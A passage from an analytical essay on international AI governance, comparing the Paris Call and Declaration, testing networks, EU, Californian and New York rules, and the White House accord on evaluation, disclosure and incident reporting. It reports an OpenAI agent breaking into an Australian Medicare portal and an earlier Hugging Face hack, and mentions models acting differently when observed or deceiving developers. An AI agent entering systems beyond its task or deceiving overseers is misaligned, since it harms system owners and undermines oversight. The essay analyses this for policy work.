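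The leaders asked companies for the tests and the independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share incident reports. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds.

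In the text published by the President of Finland, democratic and autocratic leaders justified their requests by citing risks to safety and security. They wanted companies and governments to develop and use AI in line with international law, but did not mention democracy or human rights. Some leaders would probably not have signed a text that mentioned either. By omitting both, they could agree on what they wanted done without settling what a good government owes its citizens.

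Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees, but these governments do not all have the same objection. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China, unlike the United States, as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in the French technology publication Le Monde Informatique, mentioned France's absence in its headline.

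The Call remained open to other leaders, but France, Britain and Japan supported its aims most clearly by signing a separate text, the Paris Declaration, seven weeks later. Sierra Leone, which had not signed the Call at its launch, also signed the Declaration. The other five governments that signed it, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, had all signed the Call at its launch. The Declaration listed the Call among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", and its signatories supported evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting. They did not take up the Call's proposal for an international institution, and promised only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting. If that proposal was what kept France from signing the Call in September, the disagreement was about who should hold authority, not about whether developers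 should test their models. France also has a frontier company to protect, Mistral AI, though Mistral itself signed the Declaration.

A rule can constrain a company only if an outsider can tell when the company has broken it. The Call falls well short of that standard. If a developer released a model after a week of testing by a contractor who saw only the finished product, nothing in the Call would settle whether the developer had complied, because it has no list of tests, no pass mark and no definition of sufficient access. The tests are "mandatory", but no law or penalty enforces them. It would also be hard to show that a government had failed to "explore" a new institution.

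The Paris Declaration is more specific in places. Developers promised to have mechanisms that can shut down the model operations within their control, including during training and internal use, and an inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration. But they promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without specifying who would judge that. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth.

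People who disagree about the reasons for a rule can still agree on a detailed one, even though vague texts are easier to sign. Sunstein gives the example of the US Sentencing Commission, whose members could not agree in the 1980s on whether punishment should mainly deter crime or give offenders what they deserved. They worked largely from average sentences in past cases and produced a detailed numerical table, which judges generally had to follow for almost two decades.

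Governments have also agreed on international rules without sharing the same reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lists chemicals that states must declare, and inspectors check the declarations. Its 193 members include democracies, monarchies and one-party states. Iranian and American chemists can agree that a compound is on the list without agreeing on why poison gas is wrong.

States can agree on a specific rule even if they support it for different reasons. But a dangerous AI capability is much harder to identify than a molecule. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the tester prompted it poorly, or because it behaved differently when there were signs that it was being observed. A specific AI rule therefore depends on better measurement as well as political will.

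### Equivalence and mutual recognition

Countries can share a specific goal without passing identical laws. Under the principle of equivalence, a government accepts a different foreign rule because it achieves the same level of protection as its own. The World Trade Organization applies this principle to food safety and animal and plant health. If an exporting country objectively demonstrates that its methods meet the importer's level of protection, the importer has to accept them. For example, the importer can't require its own method of killing bacteria if the exporter shows that another method makes the food equally safe.

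Mutual recognition goes further, because each government accepts the other's approvals without repeating the checks. The best-known European example is the case of Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep the liqueur out for containing less alcohol than German law required. Under the ruling, a product lawfully on sale in one member state should normally be allowed in the others, unless the importing state has a strong reason to refuse it, such as public health.

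For a frontier model, governments would have to define the goal as a result that tests must achieve. They might require any approved test to detect whether a model gives a beginner substantial help in making a listed pathogen. To compare one country's government laboratory with another's private auditor, officials could give both the same 20 models, ten of which had the dangerous ability. If the laboratory found nine of the ten and the auditor found five, with the same number of false alarms, the two systems would not be equivalent, even if their paperwork was similar.

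This approach would suit a government that accepts testing but rejects foreign regulators, as the United States might. The Paris signatories allowed for it when they referred to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities".

When countries rely on each other's safety approvals, companies have a reason to seek approval wherever the tests are weakest. An accident can also damage trust between regulators. European regulators had long relied heavily on American certification of American aircraft, but after two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, they insisted on their own review before the model could fly again in Europe. Approval of an AI model may go out of date even without an accident, because developers keep updating their models and users connect them to new tools.

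In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that many governments already work through what they call functional equivalence. They examined 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies; 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN; 99 from the African Union; and 71 from the G20. They used a large language model to help sort passages by theme, then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand. They mapped which forums shared which themes, drawing a link only when a forum had mentioned a theme at least eight times.

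APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 shared ten priorities, including education and skills, work, gender equality and climate policy. They often proposed different ways to reach similar goals. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, while ASEAN wanted organisations that use AI to have safeguards against discriminatory decisions. The African Union emphasised closing existing social gaps, and the G20 wanted more representative training data.

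*Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the research, goes further than the evidence in describing these approaches as achieving "equivalent AI safety and accountability outcomes". The researchers compared what the forums wrote, and did not measure whether a trial in Singapore and a better dataset in Kenya reduced discrimination by the same amount. The forums' memberships also overlap. Indonesia, for example, belongs to ASEAN, APEC and the G20, so some of the agreement comes from the same governments expressing the same priorities in several places.

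The study applies the idea of equivalence broadly in its discussion of data. APEC and the G20 favoured moving data across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN put more weight on local control. Turobov and colleagues conceded that these approaches "cannot be merged into one single policy framework", but still called them functionally equivalent because each solves a problem that its members face. In food safety, equivalent rules must provide the same level of protection. Rules that serve different people's needs may coexist, but they do not meet that standard.

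None of the ten common priorities was testing for dangerous capabilities, so the study is better evidence that governments can share an agenda than that they can share a frontier safety rule. Shared language can also disappear quickly. Gender equality was a priority in all four forums, two of which include the United States, but in February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement, apparently partly because of similar language.

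### Whether the agreement would last

Rawls's stability test is the hardest for AI agreements to pass. A government that supports a testing rule because it fears falling behind its rivals may drop the rule once it is safely ahead. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, blaming Russian violations. American officials also pointed to the missiles built by China, which was not bound by the treaty.

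AI could upset the balance of power much faster than missiles did. A change of leader can also weaken an agreement, even when the balance of power stays the same, as the American reversal between the Seoul and Paris summits showed.

Countries may still want tests for the most serious harms after the balance of power changes, because being ahead in AI does not protect a country from, for example, an engineered epidemic. The same reasoning applies to loss of control over AI, unless a country's leaders convince themselves that they alone can manage their systems. They may well do so, particularly when waiting for a test would let a competitor catch up.

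Having several reasons for a rule can also make support for it more durable. If a government supports a testing rule because it improves security, helps export sales and builds public confidence, it can lose one of these reasons and still keep the rule. This helps only when the reasons are fairly independent. A few years without a serious AI incident, for example, would weaken both the security case and the public's demand for action.

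Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could deepen, because people who first accept a rule reluctantly may come to value it as they see others keep it and get used to its benefits. Something similar may happen among testing institutes whose staff work together regularly, and the American institute kept much of its technical role after the change of president. But Rawls was describing a process that took generations, and developers release new frontier models every few months. The premise about durability has the least support of the four so far.

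### Thin agreement and human rights

Even a precise and lasting rule against disasters could fail to prevent other abuses. Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that AI regulation serves human rights only if the regulator can enforce rules on the main developers, has enough of the technology within its jurisdiction, and has a commitment to rights that limits both the state and the market.

In his view, none of the three main regulatory systems meets more than two of these conditions. China has powerful companies and can regulate them, but its data laws give way to national security and social stability, which in practice means the Communist Party's needs. His most serious example is Xinjiang, where the authorities have used facial recognition and predictive policing to monitor and detain Uyghurs. The United States has the most technology but weak federal rules. The European Union has the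 strongest legal commitment to rights but builds few of the leading models.

Risse may underrate the power of a large market, since American companies change their products to keep European customers. He acknowledges this influence but thinks it is weakest over the training and design of the most powerful systems.

Risse's argument raises a problem for any pact that omits rights so that China or the Gulf states will take part. He warns that regulation without a commitment to rights can become "a force multiplier for repression". Such a pact could make a repressive government look responsible. Officials might also treat the safety agreement as sufficient and put less effort into rights. Some safety measures could directly help a repressive state, especially if companies had to identify suspicious users to the authorities.

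However, refusing a narrow agreement on pathogens would not free anyone in Xinjiang, and China is unlikely to sign a strong rights treaty. Democracies can also keep stricter rules among themselves, as members of the Council of Europe convention can. Risse supports some narrow measures, including mandatory incident reporting modelled on aviation safety and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. But he would combine them with bans on exporting AI for mass surveillance and on fully autonomous decisions to kill, which are much harder to reconcile with what some governments want.

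A narrow safety text can occasionally protect people for practical reasons. In Paris, governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels to report systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Bahrain, which has imprisoned many critics, signed that promise. An engineer there probably could not rely on it, but now has a public commitment to cite.

Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons seems most likely to harm human rights when the rule gives a state new information about its own people or new power over them. For example, a rule that made companies hand over the names of everyone who had asked an AI about viruses would give the police a list of students, journalists and doctors. Drafters can limit this risk, for instance by keeping personal details out of incident reports.

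## What the shared rules on evaluation, disclosure and incident reporting require

Many rules now cover testing AI models, publishing what they can do and reporting what goes wrong. These rules overlap in subject but differ greatly in precision and legal force. The binding ones mostly require a company to inform an authority in one jurisdiction.

### Evaluation

Governments work together on testing mainly through a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, as the UK government announced. China and India are not members.

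Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held three joint testing exercises in the network's first year. In November 2024, they tested one model with two software tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and recorded how they had set up the tests. The network drew its lessons from comparing the methods, not from the model's scores.

The next exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that the testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also used an AI model to mark the answers, and its agreement with human reviewers varied too. In July 2025 the members published a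 third exercise, on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists nine participants in the exercise on agents, every network member except the United States. The Australian list for the language tests also omits the United States. But the American institute stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that the members' "preliminary consensus" reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

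In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. States compete over standards partly because a member whose draft becomes the common text has less to change at home.

The guidance is for independent testers who use existing tests that a computer can mark. They should first define what they want to measure and why, then check that the test measures it. They should mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but they can prompt models differently. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 chemistry questions correctly with a standard prompt and 65 with a prompt that suits it better. The lower score may be a fair estimate of what ordinary users will get from the model. The higher score is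 better evidence of what a determined attacker could get, so a tester looking for dangerous abilities should try to achieve it.

Two competent testers can therefore follow the guidance and report different scores for the same model. They can still compare their work if each records the prompts, the settings and any changes made during testing. Keeping these records is useful progress, since a government can't rely on a foreign test result without knowing how the tester got it.

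But the guidance leaves out many of the tests that governments need most, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do with an internet search. It also leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Ten governments have agreed on good practice for measuring some of a model's abilities, but not on what score should worry them. The members plan further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

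A larger group of countries, including China, writes AI standards through a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep reviewing its controls, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. The standard does not list dangerous capabilities or set a pass mark for models. A certified developer could still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, if its managers had followed their procedures and judged the risk acceptable.

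Both states that host frontier AI developers belong to this committee, and it can produce standards that auditors check, but its main standard covers management rather than the models themselves. The network works on tests of the models, but it does not include China and has no power to require a test.

European law comes closest to a binding duty to test. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose such risk. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to the network's guidance, the Code requires evaluations to measure what they are supposed to measure, give results that also hold outside the test, and be reproducible. Developers still have considerable discretion in deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

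### Value choices in a technical standard

Engineers can agree on how to score a chemistry test without discussing ethics, but someone has to choose what to test for, in which languages, and what result is bad enough to act on.

The network limited its agent exercise to harms that almost every government wants to prevent, so it avoided the disputes over speech that a test of political persuasion would raise. That choice could later mislead officials if they assume that a model that has passed the shared tests is safe in general.

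The choice of test languages affects who is protected. The ten languages in the 2025 exercise included Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi, which companies often neglect, but not Spanish, Arabic or Hindi. If safeguards work less well in some languages, people who speak an untested language may face a risk that nobody has measured. Testing more languages costs more, mainly for translators and human reviewers, so a dispute about equal treatment may become a dispute about who should pay.

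Thresholds involve the hardest choices. For example, officials might try a test on 10 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. With a low cut-off, the test would catch 9 dangerous models but delay 12 harmless ones. With a high cut-off, it would catch only 6 dangerous models but delay 2 harmless ones. The low cut-off catches three more dangerous models but causes ten more needless delays, so it is the better choice only for a government that considers one dangerous release worse than about three needless delays.

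Two governments that accept all of those numbers could still choose differently because their values differ, or because the delays would affect one country's companies while the danger would affect everyone. Both would probably present their arguments as technical.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), contains a threshold of this kind. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the text, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes that a model commits autonomously and loss of control. An accident that killed 40 people would fall below the threshold. A billion dollars is a tiny fraction of California's annual output but more than a tenth of Sierra Leone's, so damage that crippled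 the poorer country might not count as a catastrophe. This disparity hardly matters for a state law, but it would matter a great deal if an international agreement copied the definition.

### Disclosure

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework, a seven-part questionnaire, to show whether companies were following the code. Companies describe what they tell the public and how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, govern themselves, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. They also report on safety research and on work that serves wider human interests.

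Twenty organisations published answers in the first round, from OpenAI and Google to Japanese telecommunications companies. The OECD's 2025 review of the answers found a wide range of methods for finding and managing risks, and that many organisations were still at an early stage in marking AI-generated content. The answers are useful to companies that want to copy good practice, but less so to a government that wants to know whether one model is riskier than another. Companies answer largely in their own words, and no inspector checks the answers against what happens inside the company.

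The EU's Code of Practice calls for more disclosure, mostly to a regulator. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing severe risks, and then a report on each model that explains the tests and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Both go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

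California relies more on publication. Fisher Phillips, an American law firm, explains that developers must publish a framework describing their risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for model weights. Before they release a new model, they must also publish a report that states its intended uses and summarizes the assessments of catastrophic risk. The heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The largest penalty is $1 million for each violation. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the European maximum would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times as much.

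Still, California's approach has an advantage for foreign governments. Australian officials can read what companies publish under California's law, but they have no right to see confidential reports submitted to the EU. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance around the world. The companies covered by the law sell much the same models everywhere, so a document written for California also describes models that Australians use.

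Other American states have followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI calls the three laws "harmonized approaches" and wants a federal framework that builds on them. A company has reason to prefer one set of duties to several, but OpenAI's support also shows that it can accept this level of disclosure.

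The federal government has chosen voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a process through which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

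*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them too. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

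On 3 December the White House published dates for this work. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory duty and has no enforcement mechanism.

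Much of the accord's content would fit easily into an international agreement. Like the Paris Declaration of November 2026, it calls for independent evaluation and continuous monitoring, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. This makes it hard to argue that the Trump administration rejects such measures in principle. The accord differs mainly in who receives its reports, which go to a company's own directors and need not be published or sent to another government. That fits the administration's apparent objection to giving other states a say over American companies.

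Evaluators also have reasons unrelated to sovereignty for keeping some material secret. According to UK AISI's account of the network's work, Canada's AI Safety Institute argued for transparency about how evaluators test models, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or methods of defeating safeguards. Besides helping attackers, publishing the questions could spoil the test, because developers might train the next model on them.

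### Incident reporting

The OECD has defined common terms for AI incidents. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates legally protected rights, or harms property, communities or the environment. It defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that records from different countries would be comparable. The framework does not require anyone to file reports.

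The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code sets specific deadlines, which are shorter for events that can spread quickly. Once the company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

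California gives developers 15 days to notify its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. But the law as passed in 2025 has a much narrower definition than the OECD's. A "critical safety incident" is one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
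- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

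A short deadline does little good if nobody knows when it applies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, compared the phrase "critical safety incident" to the wording of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, under which the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A company unsure of the definition can, even in good faith, choose a reading that does not require it to report.

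Californian officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the list includes no foreign governments, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may redact what they consider trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. The office will publish anonymised summaries each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These may help researchers find patterns, but they come too late to help anyone respond to an attack in progress.

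### The Medicare breach under each rule

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company later found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government gave to parliament, to reconstruct what followed.

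OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

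The table shows how each rule applies to the case, with deadlines counted from 12 August because OpenAI certainly knew about the breach by then. Some of the rules were not yet in force, and for those the table shows what they would have added.

| Rule | Whom OpenAI would have had to tell | By when | Would the duty have applied? | Did it require OpenAI to tell Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office in Brussels | 17 August (5 days, serious cybersecurity breach) | Doubtful for an internal agent and harm outside the EU | No |
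| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August (15 days) | Probably not, since nobody died or was injured | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities | 15 August (72 hours) | No, not in force until 2027 | No |
| OECD incident framework | Nobody | No deadline | It offers a common form for reports, not a duty | No |
| Joint Commitment | The company's own board committee | No deadline | No, signed on 29 September, and voluntary | No |
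| Paris Declaration | Nobody in particular | No deadline | No, signed on 9 November, and voluntary | No, and Australia is not a signatory |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell the country whose system its agent had entered. Australian law didn't require it either, because its main duties to report data breaches and cyberattacks fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system. Here that was Services Australia, which could not report a breach it didn't know about. The quickest route to the Australian government was an email that OpenAI sent voluntarily, following the ordinary custom among security researchers of telling a system's owner about a weakness.

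The reading of Californian law in the table matters in practice. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's earlier hack of Hugging Face either. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Legislators seem to have written the law's definition for a disaster with many victims. The early incidents were intrusions that injured nobody but suggested that a developer had lost control of its agents.

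Stricter reporting deadlines alone could have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before its security team recorded what had happened, and the remaining 29 came afterwards. A rule like New York's, if it had applied and required notice to the victim, could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because a company can't report something it has not noticed. To shorten that period, a rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they work, which is closer to evaluation than to reporting.

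Australia then lost another nine days on its own side. This part of the delay looks fairly easy to fix. Each government could name one office that answers at any hour, and developers could keep the list. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already run a similar network of contact points for police cooperation. Such a list would cost little, and governments would not have to agree on a definition of human rights to set it up.

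The case offers little support for the idea that differences in values prevent incident reporting. Nobody involved defended the agent's right to enter the portal, and Australia and the United States are allied democracies with similar legal traditions. Two other explanations are more plausible. A report would bring OpenAI bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, while much of the benefit would go to Australia. The company may also simply have been slow, because it was reviewing a huge number of runs and had other victims to inform.

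### What the Paris Declaration promises

The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November knew about the Medicare case, and the declaration gave them a chance to close the gap. None of it is legally binding, but some phrases are promises, while others only state that the signatories consider something important.

The Declaration has three main commitments: a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, responsibilities for everyone involved in AI according to their role, and arrangements for sharing information and giving early warning. The table sorts the wording of these commitments by strength, using the text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

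| Subject | What signatories promise | What they only recognise or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To establish a common framework, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Which standards and tools would support the framework, and what the repository could contain |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | To whom, when and in how much detail |
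| Incident reporting | A general commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning; channels for whistleblowers | The value of common incident classes and of timely sharing; whether a new mechanism would help |
| Control and liability | Developers will have ways to shut down models that they control | The need for laws that clarify who is accountable when harm crosses borders |

The strongest commitment in the text is probably to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Its effect depends on what standards those authorities have adopted. A French company has European standards to comply with. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the US federal government had set no binding safety standard for frontier models by the time they signed, so the commitment was easy for them to keep.

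The wording on incidents is weaker than the wording on evaluation. The signatories "agree to publish" evaluation findings, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing information about them in time. They considered rapid alert systems "essential" but didn't say who would run one. If another agent entered a foreign health portal, OpenAI could wait 29 days before telling anyone without clearly violating any sentence in the Declaration. Critics could accuse it of ignoring the spirit of the text, which might have some effect on a company that values its reputation.

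The wording may differ because developers and governments have more to lose from incident reports than from published evaluation findings. A developer that publishes evaluation findings chooses when to test and can prepare its explanation, while an incident report usually contains bad news and comes at a bad time for the developer. For governments, an incident report may also reveal a weakness in their own systems or a spying operation that used the same method.

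The published versions of the Declaration show that some of its content was still changing on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. In the Canadian text, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French presidency, adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch text.

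Verification means checking that others do what they promised, so the word would matter in a treaty. The Declaration sets out no procedure for it, names no inspectors, and gives no government the right to examine another country's developers.

Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text. Google and Meta had signed the American accord six weeks earlier. They may have disliked something in the Paris text, such as its promises of public disclosure, or they may not have wanted to join an initiative their own government was staying out of. They probably didn't object to independent scrutiny itself, since they had accepted outside auditors in Washington.

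### How far agreement has gone on each subject

Agreement has gone furthest on disclosure. The EU and California both require the largest developers to document how they manage severe risks and what they found in a new model, and New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects. The Hiroshima framework and the Paris Declaration contain requests for similar information, but these are not legally binding. Disclosure also needs less cooperation between governments than the other subjects, because a published document is available in every country at once. The burden on developers is fairly small, since they write most of the material for their own use anyway and can leave out their most valuable secrets.

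Evaluation comes next. Ten members, including the United States, have agreed on detailed good practice for one kind of test, which is more technical agreement between governments than exists on disclosure. Evaluation could reasonably come first if the ranking considered only what governments have worked out together, and not legal force. But the guidance is voluntary, excludes agents and does not define which results are unacceptable. A test begins to cost somebody money when that is decided, because the decision can delay a product.

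Of the three areas, incident reporting is the least advanced, even though it has the most precise deadlines. The EU sets its deadlines in days and New York will set them in hours, but they use different definitions and require reports only to their own officials. No rule examined here requires a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its model has entered. Such a warning mainly benefits the country that receives it, while the developer and its home state bear the embarrassment and legal risk. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents, perhaps because each expects to need warnings from the other. Australia has no frontier developer, so it has few warnings to offer in return.

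## What consensus means as a way of making rules, and what it achieves

The international texts on AI are weaker than European or Californian law partly because of how governments adopt them. A parliament can pass a law that two-fifths of its members oppose, but most international bodies adopt a text only when no member objects, which gives the least willing government strong influence over the wording. Diplomats call this consensus, but engineers and scientists use the same word for quite different procedures.

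### Forms of consensus

In the United Nations General Assembly, the president asks whether anyone objects to a draft and, if no one does, declares it adopted. The 1994 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) defines consensus more exactly, as a decision to which no member present at the meeting formally objects. A government that stays away, or that dislikes the text but keeps quiet, therefore can't block a decision.

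Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote because it requires only that no government blocks the draft. Suppose 60 of 100 governments like a draft, 30 don't care, and 10 dislike it but would rather not block it in public. The draft passes by consensus, but it would fail if it needed 100 votes in favour.

The General Assembly can vote when consensus fails, and often does. The WTO's rules also allow votes, but its members almost never hold them. The G20, a group of large economies, has no charter or voting procedure. When its members can't agree, the host usually issues a "chair's statement", which describes the discussion without committing everyone to it. The AI task force's meeting in Cape Town in September 2025 ended with one, the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025).

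The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives no single participant a veto. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes of participating countries are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If only 30 participating countries voted, a draft would pass with seven opponents and fail with eight.

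The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". The chair of a working group may ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly which side has more support without producing a count. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that the quality of the objections matters more than the numbers. If five engineers raise a serious objection that nobody can answer, a hundred supporters are not enough. But if the group has examined an objection and found a good answer to it, the work can go ahead even though the objectors are still unhappy.

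Rough consensus suits questions that have better and worse technical answers. A government that opposes a testing rule because its companies would bear the cost hasn't made a technical mistake that a chair can correct. The method could still help with the technical parts of a rule, such as how to prompt a model during a test.

Agreement among scientists about evidence does not bind any government. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that over 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report, with advice from a panel nominated by more than thirty governments. The experts decide what goes into the report and can describe where they disagree. Governments have more control over the UN's climate reports, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

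The Singapore Consensus, which first appeared in 2025 and has a 2026 edition, is an agreement about research priorities. Researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, listed the safety problems that most need work, such as measuring risks and keeping control of a system after release. Rival laboratories can agree on such a list because all of them would benefit from a better way to detect a dangerous model. But researchers who agree that loss of control deserves study may still disagree about whether a government should delay a release because of it.

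### What governments gain from consensus

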